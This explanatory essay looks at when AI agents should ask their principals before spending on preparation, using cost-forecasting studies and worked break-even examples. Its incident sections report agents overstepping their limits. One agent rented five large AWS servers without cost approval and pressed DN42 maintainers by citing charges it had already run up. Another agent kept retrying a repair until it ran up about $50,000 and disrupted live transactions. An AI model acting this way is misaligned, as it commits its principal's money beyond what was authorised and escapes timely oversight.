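# When an autonomous agent should ask before costly preparation

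## What a preparatory detour is and why asking has a price

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to work through many steps of a task someone has given it. It can run code, send messages, buy services and rent computers. On many tasks it can either start at once or prepare first, for instance by writing a program that will do the job faster. Preparing takes time or money, occasionally far more than the task is worth, and the person who set the task has rarely said how much is acceptable. The agent can ask, but a question takes up that person's attention, and the work may stop until they answer.

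To decide well whether to ask, an agent has to judge what the preparation will cost, whether it will save more than it costs, what the person has already agreed to, and whether an answer would be worth the interruption. In May 2026 one agent went ahead without asking, and within about a day its operator had a bill for several thousand dollars.

### The DN42 incident

DN42 is a private network that hobbyists run to practise using the technology of the internet's backbone. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, recounts how an agent working for JertLinc opened a request in the network's registry on 9 May. The agent wrote that its user wanted it to join DN42 and build an index of the network. It had until the following week, when the user's access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, would expire. Building the index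 requires port scanning, which means probing addresses to see which machines and services respond. Lan Tian adds that port scans are fairly common on DN42, where people usually announce them first and keep the rate reasonable.

The agent's instructions barred it from writing code in repositories, so it asked the DN42 maintainers to do the registration for it. They refused and told it to get its operator's permission. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post based on Lan Tian's account and drafted with AI assistance, the agent asked and the operator said yes. The agent then submitted a registration and attached a plan to scan an entire block of addresses every hour, at 100 gigabits per second, from five large AWS servers.

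The agent started the servers on its own initiative. The software news site InfoQ reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) that the agent then applied its deployment template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole set-up. The operator noticed a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 reached their card. AWS later cut the bill to $1,894. The DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have handled the job.

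The original charge is larger than the plan explains. AWS lists the server type, the m8g.12xlarge, with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, so five of them would provide the planned 100 gigabits. Holori's *AWS m8g.48xlarge Price* lists a server four times that size at $8.617 an hour in one US region. At a quarter of that price, about $2.15 an hour, five servers would cost roughly $260 a day. The operator's charge was 25 times as much. The duplicated deployments probably account for part of the gap. One DN42 member wrote of 30 servers, though even 30 would cost only about $1,550 a day at that price. Load balancers and outgoing traffic may have added the rest. DN42 members also set out to waste the operator's money once they had decided the agent was malicious. The figure of $6,531.30 rests on the operator's word, and at least one reader on Hacker News, a forum for programmers,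 could not tell whether the affair was real or performance art.

Even so, the plan was out of proportion to the task from the start. The five servers would have cost $260 a day in total, or about $7,800 a month, and they could not have scanned the block the agent proposed, which holds about 2^120 addresses. One DN42 member estimated that scanning a single subdivision of 2^64 addresses at 100 gigabits per second would take about a thousand years. The $5 estimate presumably refers to a smaller task, scanning only the addresses that people actually use.

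The operator's account consists of a few messages. When they shut the agent down, they complained of "the cost too high and much charges on card" and promised a smaller agent with a restricted key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. Someone writing as the operator then asked the DN42 mailing list for donations towards the bill. In chat logs that InfoQ quotes, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

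If asked beforehand, the operator would probably have set the same limit of 100 megabits, a thousandth of the rate the agent planned for. The agent should have asked after it had a plan and before it started the first server. It could have calculated the price by multiplying the list price by five, and the operator was available, having answered a question about permission earlier that day. That question was about writing code in a repository, which cost nothing. The operator had made a rule about repositories but none about spending, and the agent asked only when a rule applied.

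The operator might have agreed if the agent had asked only for permission to set up some infrastructure, since someone who approves one request without much thought may approve the next. A request that included the hourly price would have been harder to approve without much thought. A commenter on Hacker News suggested that the operator might have asked about the cost if they had needed to start the servers by hand.

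The agent also had a later chance to ask. The maintainers had not accepted the registration, so the servers had no network to scan. The operator was still asking for that acceptance after stopping the agent. The agent told the maintainers that its servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour", as a reason to hurry. If it had told its operator the same thing, the bill would probably have been much smaller.

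### Terms

The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that bears the cost. In the DN42 case, the principal was JertLinc. The maintainers could answer the agent's questions about registration, but they had no authority to approve its spending.

A preparatory detour is work that does not advance the task directly but that the agent does to make the task cheaper, better or possible. The direct route is to do the task with what the agent already has. The two can be hard to tell apart. The DN42 scan had to run on some machine, so a $5 server was arguably part of the task, while the five large servers were a detour to speed it up. The distinction also depends on what the principal asked for. Collecting prices is the whole task if the principal wants a price list, but a detour if the principal wants a recommendation.

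A check-in is any pause in which the agent asks the principal for information, a choice or approval. Check-ins are routine. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and used Claude to classify why the agent had stopped. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing credentials or access (12%) and seeking approval before an action (11%). Cost is not listed separately among the common reasons, although it may well lie behind some of the choices and approvals.

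The implicit budget is the time and money the principal would let the agent spend, though they have stated no figure. The principal may never have thought about the number; JertLinc seems to have realized what theirs was on seeing the bill. The implicit budget can differ from what the agent is able to spend. The AWS key allowed thousands of dollars of charges because of how the operator had configured the account, which is weak evidence of what the operator wanted. The implicit budget is part of the agent's scope of autonomy, which is the set of sub-goals, side effects and spending it is allowed without asking again.

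### Four kinds of detour

Building a tool is the most familiar detour. An agent with a folder of invoices can read them one at a time, or it can first write a program that reads them all. Nearly all the effort in the second approach goes into writing the program, which is worthwhile only if there turn out to be enough invoices.

An agent can also prepare by acquiring a skill. If it is asked to repair software in a programming language it handles badly, it might first work through the manual and some practice problems and keep notes, or train a smaller model on worked examples. Such preparation is harder for the principal to judge than tool-building, because an hour of practice may leave nothing to inspect.

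Gathering information is a detour when the principal wants something other than the information itself. An agent choosing a supplier might buy a market report or order samples from six firms. The expense pays off only if the information could change the choice. If only one supplier can deliver on time, even a good report is wasted.

Finally, an agent can obtain compute or access, for example by renting servers, subscribing to a database, or requesting credentials for a company system. In DN42, the agent sought membership of the network and rented machines to use once it was in. It did this in the wrong order, paying for the machines while its membership was still in doubt. Unlike the other kinds of preparation, rented compute keeps costing money while the agent waits or after it has moved on to something else. Building a tool, for example, takes effort only while the agent works on it.

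### Over-asking and under-asking

An agent over-asks when it asks a question whose answer isn't worth the interruption, and under-asks when it fails to ask one whose answer is. Whether it has made either error depends on what it could have known at the time. A question to which the principal replies "yes, of course" may still have been a good one, if a "no" was likely enough and the sum large enough. Similarly, renting servers without asking can be under-asking even if the agent happens to spend little.

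Users readily notice under-asking because it ends in a bill or a lost afternoon. Anthropic found that 17% of the times users interrupted Claude Code, they did so because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. The harm from over-asking is harder to notice because it is spread over many small pauses.

The simplest way to rule out under-asking is to have the agent ask about everything. This works tolerably well on short tasks but breaks down as tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, as about 12 hours on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Newer models can probably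 take on longer tasks, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that progress was fast and getting harder to measure. The agent's own running time may be quite different from its time horizon. Suppose a 12-hour job takes 300 steps and the agent asks about each one. If the principal needs two minutes to read and answer each question, the answers alone take ten hours, nearly as long as a skilled person would have needed for the whole job. The agent also has to wait whenever the principal is asleep or in a meeting.

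Users seem to reach the same conclusion by experience. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. New users switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. They still pay attention, since experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

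An agent that never asks and leaves it to the principal to step in often works well enough for code, which the principal can watch as it appears, but it works badly for spending. AWS billing data lags by up to 24 hours, InfoQ notes, and the budget alerts run on the same data, so they fire after the money has been spent. AWS does log the launch of a server within minutes, but someone has to have set up an alert for it. JertLinc had not, and for most of a day the agent was better placed than its principal to know what was happening. A hard cap, meaning a spending limit that the surrounding system enforces, would have contained the damage, but it would not have helped the agent decide whether spending the money below the cap made sense.

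Forbidding detours altogether also removes the need to ask. An agent under that rule cannot run up a bill for servers, but it also reads several hundred invoices one by one when a short program could have read them all. The principal can easily miss this loss, because they see only a finished task and a cost that looks normal.

### The contract example

A small example with invented numbers shows how to calculate when a question is worth asking. An agent has to extract the main terms, such as renewal dates and payment deadlines, from 20 contracts. It can read them directly, which costs $2 per contract, or it can first build an extraction tool. The tool works with probability 0.7, saving the full $2 on every contract. With probability 0.3 it fails, and the agent loses the money spent on building it and still has to read the contracts directly. The agent learns whether the tool works only after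 paying for it.

In the cheap version of the example, the tool costs $40 to build, and in the expensive version it costs $250. The versions are otherwise identical, and the agent does not choose which one it faces.

The agent also doesn't know whether the principal has 400 more contracts of the same kind on the way. As far as it can tell, the chance is 50%. A working tool would handle those contracts too.

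| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Contracts in hand | 20 |
| Cost of reading one directly | $2 |
| Probability that the tool works | 0.7 |
| Saving per contract if it works | $2 |
| Cost of building the tool, cheap version | $40 |
| Cost of building the tool, expensive version | $250 |
| Further contracts that may arrive | 400 |
| Probability that they arrive | 0.5 |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that a working tool takes no time or money to run and is as accurate as direct reading. The tool works on either all of the contracts or none, and a failure is obvious at once. The principal knows whether the 400 contracts are coming, and the agent can find out only by asking.

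## Estimating what the detour will cost

The contract example gave the tool a price of $40 or $250. A real agent has to estimate the price, and how hard this is depends on what it will be spending. The DN42 agent could have looked up the price of its servers, but an agent that sets out to write an extraction tool can't look up a total, because it doesn't know how many attempts the tool will take.

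*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these two kinds of spending external and internal. The internal budget is the computation an agent uses for its own reading and reasoning. It consists mainly of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write and that providers bill for. The external budget covers the resources the agent's actions commit, such as money, time or warehouse space. Each resource can have its own limit, and saving on one may mean spending more on another. For example, a cheap server may finish the job after the deadline. The principal usually pays for both budgets, so an agent should include its own computation when estimating what a detour will cost.

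### Forecasts before the work starts

The obvious way to get a forecast is to ask the agent for one. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each agent could look through the code and run preliminary commands, but then had to estimate how many tokens a repair would take instead of making it. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with what the same models used when they attempted the repairs.

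The forecasts were poor. The best correlation between predicted and actual token use was 0.39, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. All eight models tended to underestimate, especially for input tokens, the text that the model reads. Input grows quickly on a long task because the agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step.

Forecasting also adds to the cost. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task and Claude Sonnet 4.5's about a third as much, but the forecasts of two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task itself. When a forecast costs that much, the principal would do better to let the agent start work.

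Some of the error is unavoidable, because the same model can spend very different amounts on the same task. The most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and thirty times as much in extreme cases. Experts' estimates of how long a problem would take a developer were also a poor guide to cost. About 7% of the problems they put at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they put at over an hour. Bai and colleagues conclude that a model's own forecast is too rough to serve as a price, but may be good enough to identify expensive tasks so that the agent can ask the user for approval before starting them.

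Measuring the cost of a task with a trial run works better than asking the model to estimate it. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five software problems, varying the detail of the instructions and the model's reasoning effort. Smékal used four problems to learn which combinations were relatively expensive, then predicted costs on the fifth. With no trial runs on that problem, the median error was 161%. One trial run, costing 11 cents, reduced it to 36%. Ten reduced it only a little further, to 25%.

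Smékal's trial was a complete attempt at the problem on a cheap setting, and on most of the problems such attempts nearly always succeeded. An agent with a one-time job would therefore usually have finished it by the time it had a forecast. The method suits work that recurs or splits into similar pieces. For the extraction tool, the nearest equivalent would be to build a rough version for one contract and see what that costs. It is uncertain how well this would predict the cost of the full tool, since the hard part may be the contracts with unusual layouts.

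The same experiment showed that cost depends on how well the principal has described the task. Replacing a full description with a short statement of what the user wanted raised the cost by about 30% overall, and by 115% on one of the five problems. Asking a question that clarifies the task can therefore lower the cost as well as improve the forecast.

An agent also has to convert tokens into money, and a total token count is not enough because providers charge much more for text the model writes than for text it rereads from a cache. In Smékal's runs, written text made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. Bai and colleagues found that rereading was Claude Sonnet 4.5's largest expense because there was so much of it. The agent needs its own model's prices and a rough estimate of how many steps it will take.

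### Estimating again during the work

A forecast made at the start doesn't reflect what the agent learns later. A project manager would revise the estimate at each milestone, give a range, and warn people if the project could no longer succeed. Lin and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do the same.

Lin and colleagues first let an agent carry out a task with no budget limit, and recorded every step, how much it used and whether the task succeeded. Then, for each step except the last, they showed the same model only the history up to that point, a summary of what it had used so far and the limit for the whole task. The model had to give a lower and an upper estimate of how much more the task would use, or answer "impossible" if it thought it could no longer finish within the limit. They used recordings because making an estimate takes tokens, which would otherwise have been mixed in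 with those used for the task.

They scored the ranges only on runs that eventually succeeded. If the true remaining cost is R and the model's range runs from L to H, the score is

score = 1 − (H − L) / R, if L ≤ R ≤ H and the range is narrower than R; otherwise 0.

Suppose the agent actually needs another $160. A range of $120 to $220 contains that figure and is $100 wide, so it scores 1 − 100/160, or 0.375. A range of $150 to $170 scores 0.875. Ranges of $100 to $150 and $170 to $220 both miss and score 0, as does an answer of "impossible" on a successful run. The two missed ranges get the same score, but only the first would give the principal an unwelcome surprise, because it underestimates the cost.

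The experiment covered four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can make irreversible mistakes, with a limit of 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1, in which the agent answers questions by combining several searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench, the source of the software problems that Bai and colleagues used, with a limit of 160 steps.
- Warehouse, a simulated electronics business built on real sales data, in which the agent orders stock and manages cash with limits on money, time and storage.

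The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Lin and colleagues recorded 128 runs per model in each environment except SWE-bench, where they recorded 64.

Even the best combination of model and environment, Gemini on Warehouse, produced ranges that contained the true cost only half the time. This may be partly because the models were told to give the tightest range that still covered the true cost, without a specified confidence level. An agent deciding whether to spend someone's money needs a cautious upper estimate more than a narrow range, so it would be better to ask for an amount that the true cost has a 90% chance of staying under.

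Success at a task was only weakly related to estimating its cost well. Lin and colleagues report that success correlated at about 0.35 with both the accuracy of the cost ranges and the judgement of whether a task was feasible. Warehouse has no success rate, but their published results for the other three environments give a correlation of roughly 0.45 on either measure. Most of that comes from Qwen3-235B, which did badly at both the tasks and the estimates. Among the other four models, the correlation between success and accurate ranges is close to zero. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 solved 58% of the problems and Opus solved 72%, but 44% of GPT-5.2's ranges contained the true cost, compared with 30% of Opus's. A principal therefore can't assume that an agent with a good record of finished work also gives good estimates.

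In all 20 pairings of model and environment, the models' ranges were more often too low than too high, which agrees with what Bai and colleagues found for forecasts made before work started. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, and the two Claude models were the most accurate.

The models were also slow to detect failure. On runs that would fail, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth. Seeing more of the run didn't always help. Gemini's judgements of feasibility on Sokoban were much better over the whole run than at the first step, but Qwen's on SWE-bench were worse over the whole run.

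Newer models may estimate better. Bai and colleagues found that forecasts improved with each generation of Claude Sonnet, and Lin and colleagues found that weaker models were more optimistic. They also ran all five models with reasoning set low or switched off, which may have made the estimates worse, and found that training improved a small model's estimates. But Smékal's results for Kimi K3 don't show whether newer models can predict their own costs, because the forecasts came from a statistical formula rather than the model.

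### Stopping early

Late warnings can still be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model answered "impossible". This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have ended some runs that went on to succeed, lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

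The results behind these averages differ greatly between environments. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the five models in Lin and colleagues' results. A false alarm is an answer of "impossible" during a run that later succeeded.

| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms, as a share of estimates on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
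| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

The Warehouse test accounts for 545 of the 562 false alarms, and also for the largest savings. It is the least natural of the four tests, because a business has no obvious point of success. After the runs were recorded, Lin and colleagues assigned each one a cash target and limits, chosen so that half the runs would fail. On the software problems, which are closer to the kind of preparation an agent might do, stopping early saved up to half the wasted tokens with no false alarms, though this result is based on only 18 to 40 failed runs per model.

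When an agent with a principal concludes that a task is impossible, it can pause and ask instead of stopping altogether. If the agent is wrong, the principal can tell it to carry on, so the mistake causes an interruption rather than an unfinished task. It is therefore reasonable for the agent to pause on weaker warnings than would justify stopping automatically.

### When to return to the principal

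The same estimates give a simple rule for checking in while a detour is under way. The agent adds what it has already spent to its upper estimate of what remains, and returns to the principal if

money spent + upper estimate of remaining cost > authorised sum.

Suppose the principal has authorised $250 for the extraction tool. The agent has spent $100 and now expects to need another $120 to $220, for a total of $220 to $320. Because the total could exceed $250, the agent should ask, even though it might still finish within the limit.

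If the agent relied on its lower estimate, it would carry on. If it waited until the money ran out, it would have spent $250 and might have no working tool when it asked. Asking now lets the principal choose whether to add $70, settle for a simpler tool, or have the agent read the 20 contracts directly for $40.

The rule produces unnecessary questions when the range is wide, as it often is at the start of a detour. A small trial may narrow the range and be less of a burden than an interruption. The agent should also apply the rule separately to each limit the principal has set. Even if a tool will stay within $250, the agent should check in if the tool may not be ready by the time the contracts are due.

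The amount spent should include everything the agent has committed to, billed or not. An agent that relied on AWS's delayed billing data could count its spending as zero while its servers ran. The upper estimate should also include charges that build up while the agent waits for an answer. At list price, the five DN42 servers would have cost about $11 an hour. If the principal had taken eight hours to reply and the agent had left the servers running, the wait would have added nearly $90.

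How often the agent should update its estimate depends on how much effort estimating takes. Adding up list prices takes almost none, so the agent can do it before every purchase. A thorough forecast of its own work can take a sizeable fraction of the effort the task itself requires, so it makes more sense at milestones or when a step far exceeds its estimate.

Between forecasts, the agent can estimate the remaining cost from its average spending per step. If the first four of ten planned steps have cost $100, the other six will cost about $150 at the same rate. Lin and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with this kind of projection on Warehouse. The models were mostly better at predicting storage use, but the projection was often about as good at predicting total spending. The projection will be too low if the hard steps come last or the plan grows.

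### Correcting for optimism

Models tend to estimate too low, so the agent should adjust its upper estimate before using the rule. If it has a record of earlier detours, it can divide the amount spent on each one after the upper estimate was made by that estimate, then find the ratio that nine out of ten detours stayed below. It multiplies its new upper estimate by this ratio. If the ratio is 1.3, the $220 in the example becomes $286. The $100 already spent is known and needs no adjustment, so the upper total rises from $320 to $386.

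An agent without such a record could use a correction factor from another source as a rough guide. Smékal found that after one trial run, the forecast had to be multiplied by 1.9 for the true cost to fall below it in 90% of cases, and after ten runs the factor was still 1.7. If the agent's central forecast for the extraction tool were $140, multiplying by 1.9 would give $266, which is above the $250 limit, so the agent would ask before starting rather than go ahead on the uncorrected forecast.

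Smékal's factor comes from one model and five software problems, and it corrects a forecast based on measurement. A forecast the agent makes without measurements probably needs a larger factor. The factor suits a central forecast. An upper estimate already allows for some bad luck, so applying the factor to it would count the same uncertainty twice.

The record has to include detours that the agent abandoned or that a limit cut off. These often take the most work, so leaving them out makes past estimates look more accurate than they were. Smékal ran into this problem with an initial limit of 60 steps per run, which mostly cut off runs with sparse descriptions because they took longer. After Smékal doubled the limit, 108 of the 112 affected runs finished. When an agent gives up on a detour, it should record the work it did as a minimum, because finishing would have taken more.

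Multiplying every estimate by the same factor corrects the average error but does not help the agent tell costly detours from low-cost ones, because the correlation between forecast and actual cost stays the same. An agent with weak forecasts will still ask about some low-cost detours and fail to ask about some costly ones. With a higher factor, it will miss fewer costly detours, but the principal will have to answer more questions.

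### Money already spent

The $100 the agent has already spent counts towards the limit, because the principal agreed to a total. It isn't a reason to continue, because the agent can't recover it. When deciding whether to continue, the agent should compare only the remaining cost with what the finished tool would be worth.

Suppose the expected remaining cost is $170, the middle of the agent's range, and spending it will certainly produce a working tool. If the tool would be worth $150 to the principal, the agent should recommend stopping, because finishing would lose another $20. Wanting something to show for the first $100 doesn't change this. If the tool would be worth $200, the agent should recommend finishing it. The project would still lose money, since the total cost would be $270, but finishing would reduce the loss from $100 to $70. The agent would still need permission to continue,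 because the expected total is above the $250 that the principal authorised.

Past spending is still evidence of what the rest will cost. If the agent expected to be halfway through after $100 but has built only a quarter of the tool, it should raise its estimate for the remainder.

Agents tend to carry on with hopeless work. Bai and colleagues compared 230 software problems that all eight models solved with 100 that none of them solved. The models generally used more tokens on the problems they failed. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models lack a reliable way to recognise that they cannot solve a problem, so the extra tokens need not reflect an attempt to justify earlier effort. Runs with high token use also contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, which an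 agent can count as a warning sign without making any forecast.

### The accounting agent

Repeated attempts can quickly become expensive. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultants, includes the case of a financial company that set an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts, with permission to read and change its billing databases. Churchill (2026) gives the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent found a corrupted value in one record, and when its formatting tool failed on the record, it kept trying to force a correction. In less than an hour, with no attacker involved, it made over 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

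Repairing the value was a detour, since the agent's task was to reconcile the accounts. It would have been more direct to set the record aside for a person and carry on with the others. The first few repair attempts may well have been reasonable, since they cost a little over $3 each on average and a successful one would have saved someone from having to deal with the record.

After a few identical failures, though, the agent had no grounds for any upper limit on the remaining cost, because nothing suggested the next attempt would go differently. An agent in that position should assume the cost could exceed whatever budget it has, and ask. Even with $250 authorised for the repair and no forecast, the agent would have returned to the principal after about 75 calls if it had simply tracked its spending.

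At more than four calls a second, those 75 calls would have taken less than 20 seconds. An agent that reviewed its costs every hour would have spent the $50,000 before its first review, so agents need to check their costs after a set amount of spending rather than time. They also need a hard cap on spending, since an agent stuck in a loop may never stop to make an estimate.

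## Working out whether the preparation pays for itself

To decide whether to go ahead, an agent needs to estimate the resources the preparation will take, how likely the preparation is to succeed, how much the result will save each time, and how many times the result will be useful.

Suppose a tool costs C to build, works with probability p, and saves s per use if it works. Over N uses it saves N × p × s on average. The tool pays for itself if that is more than C, so the break-even number of uses is

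N = C / (p × s).

In the contract example, either tool saves an average of $1.40 per contract (0.7 × $2). The $40 tool therefore breaks even at 29 contracts (40 / 1.40 = 28.6) and the $250 tool at 179 (250 / 1.40 = 178.6). The agent has 20 contracts, so it should build neither tool for those alone.

The 400 contracts that may follow change the answer. The table shows the average gain or loss from building each tool.

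| Contracts | $40 tool | $250 tool |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −$12 | −$222 |
| 420 | +$548 | +$338 |

The $40 tool is worth building if the chance of further contracts is above about 2%, and the $250 tool if it is above about 40%. The agent's guess of 50% is above both thresholds, but only narrowly above the second. If the true chance were one in three, the $250 tool would lose about $35 on average.

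The agent can estimate from its own experience how much work the tool will take and how likely it is to work. The number of future uses depends on the principal's plans, which often only the principal knows, so it is a natural thing to ask about. For example, an agent given a folder of 20 contracts can't tell from the folder whether it is a one-time job or the first of many batches.

The saving per use should also exclude the cost of running the tool. If running the tool and checking its output cost 50 cents per contract, the break-even points would rise to 39 and 239. Skills, which are packages of instructions and files that an agent loads for a recurring kind of task, have similar costs. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) traces their running costs to text that stays in the agent's context and to extra steps that the instructions lead it to take. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey,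 counts the costs of building, accessing and managing a skill.

### What it costs to build a tool

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) spread the cost of making a tool over many uses. GPT-4 wrote a short program for each of six kinds of problem, using three examples to write it and three more to test it. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then used the program to solve the remaining problems. At the time, a GPT-4 call cost over 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 Turbo call. If writing a program took ten GPT-4 calls, it would cost as much as 150 calls to the cheaper model. Using the program instead of calling GPT-4 would save the price of 14 cheaper calls on each problem, so the program would pay for itself by the 11th problem.

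The chance of success varied with the task and the model. GPT-4's programs passed their tests in 25 of 30 attempts. They succeeded three times in five on logic puzzles and meeting scheduling, and every time on word sorting. GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs always succeeded on three kinds of problem and always failed on the other three. They failed on the harder problems mostly because they were not general enough and might work only on the examples. An agent should therefore estimate p from its record with similar tools, not from an overall success rate.

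A tool can also change the quality of the work. With the tool, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 80% of the logic puzzles, compared with 89% for GPT-4 working directly. On meeting scheduling, accuracy was 100% with the tool, compared with 56% for GPT-4. The saving per use should account for the cost of any extra errors. If an extraction tool missed one renewal date, the principal could lose far more than the $2 saved on that contract.

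More recent evidence comes from Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* They studied whether an agent can turn a skill into programs, so that the model doesn't have to reason through the instructions every time. They express the break-even condition in tokens:

N × (m₀ − m) > k,

where m₀ is the cost of a direct run, m is the cost of a run with the programs, and k is the cost of writing them. There is no separate probability of success because m includes the cost of recovering from failures.

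In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the programs before trying the task. On the 84 tasks that finished in time, a run with the programs typically used 29% fewer tokens than a direct run. Counting the tokens spent writing the programs, a single use took 24% more tokens than a direct run, and 58 of the tasks used more. A program visibly failed on 32 tasks, where the typical saving per run was only 8%. On ten others, a program gave a wrong answer without an error message, and nine of those runs scored zero. The contract example doesn't account for these hidden failures.

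Results were much better when the agent did the task once directly and then wrote the programs from a recording of that run. The system also replayed the programs before accepting them. Later runs of the same request used 81% fewer tokens with Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, at similar quality. Across all tasks, the programs broke even after 1.1 reuses with Sonnet and 1.5 with Opus. They broke even this soon because writing them cost no more than about one and a half direct runs. The $40 extraction tool costs as much as reading 20 contracts and the $250 tool as much as reading 125, so both need far more uses to break even.

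The approach of doing the task first still applies. If the agent reads one contract directly before building the tool, it gives up an average saving of $1.40. If what it learns raises the tool's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.8, one break-even point falls from 29 to 25 contracts and the other from 179 to 157.

### Waiting to see whether a task recurs

When tasks arrive one at a time, an agent can wait for evidence that a tool will be useful again. To do this, Cai and colleagues added a third model that recognised new kinds of problem. Their system solved these problems directly and saved them until it had enough examples to build a tool.

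*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether models wait without such a system. In each session a model faced 60 maths problems of eight types and could write at most three scripts, each reusable on later problems of the same type. Three types were common and five were rare, but the model wasn't told which. The best approach was to wait until a type appeared a second time before writing a script for it.

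All four models mostly did this in an equivalent game about collecting coloured balls. Of the colours they chose to keep, they chose only 4% to 28% at first sight. But when they had to write working scripts, 88% to 100% of their scripts were for a type they had just seen for the first time. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two GPT models ran with reasoning switched off.

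Wang and Xu also deducted points for each script, though only for Haiku. A solved problem earned one point and a script lost up to 24. At the highest deduction, almost no script could earn back the points it lost. Haiku still committed to a script at 99% of its first-sight opportunities when it could write three. It averaged −38.5 points, when it could have scored zero by building nothing. In the ball game it committed at only 6% of such opportunities, but it still averaged −33.4. It seems to have delayed most of its commitments rather than given them up.

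The sessions were designed to penalize early building, but in simulations that drew the types' frequencies at random, waiting for a type to appear twice before building scored only slightly higher than building at once (37.0 points against 36.7). Building early isn't necessarily a mistake, but an agent that builds without considering the price is a risk to whoever pays for it.

Common advice on when to build a tool also tends to leave out the resources needed to build it. *SkillCraft* (2026), which tests how well agents save and reuse skills, lets the agent decide when to save one but suggests doing so for repetitive operations such as processing many files. Processing 20 contracts fits that description, but neither extraction tool would save enough on them to make up for building it.

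Wang and Xu suggest separating the decision to build a solver from the work of building it. When the models only had to declare which types they wanted a solver for, Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol never committed to one the first time they saw a type. Nobody has yet tested a full system built this way, but an agent can work out the break-even number with very little effort before it writes any code.

### Paying for information

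The break-even rule suits tools that the agent will use many times. Information can be worth gathering even if it improves only one decision, so the agent has to compare the likely result of acting now with that of finding out more first.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studied this choice using a puzzle with a prize in one of three boxes. The model could commit to a box or check one first, but each check multiplied the value of the prize by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The best strategy is to commit to the most likely box if its probability is above γ, and otherwise to check it. If γ is 0.6, for example, the model should commit if that box has a 70% chance of holding the prize, but check it first if the chance is 50%.

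Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the best strategy in 94% of puzzles when it was given the probabilities and could reason before answering. The rate was 20% when it had the probabilities but answered without reasoning, and 23% when it could reason but didn't have the probabilities. The last comparison is a little unfair, because the best choice depends on the probabilities.

Real tasks don't come with probabilities, so Ding and colleagues had to estimate them. In one test the model could answer a factual question directly or search first, with the reward for a correct answer multiplied by γ if it searched. Searching is worthwhile if

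γ × (chance of being right after searching) ≥ (chance of being right without searching).

Suppose the chance of success is 60% with a search and 30% without one. If γ is 0.6, searching is worth 0.36, which is more than 0.30, so the model should search. If γ is 0.4, searching is worth only 0.24, so the model should answer directly.

The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was about 62 percentage points. Adjusting the confidence to match past results reduced the gap to 3 points, but giving the model the adjusted figures raised its average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293, a much smaller gain than in the puzzle.

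In another experiment, the model had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test its assumptions about the format first or run its code right away. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, it always tested first, even when tests carried a relatively large penalty. When Ding and colleagues supplied estimates of the likely formats during training, its choices varied with the penalties. The average reward again rose only slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268.

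An agent deciding whether to build a tool should adjust its confidence in the same way. If it estimates a 90% chance that the $250 extraction tool will work, the tool appears to break even at 139 contracts. If only 70% of the similar tools it has built have worked, 179 contracts is a better estimate.

### Planning several purchases

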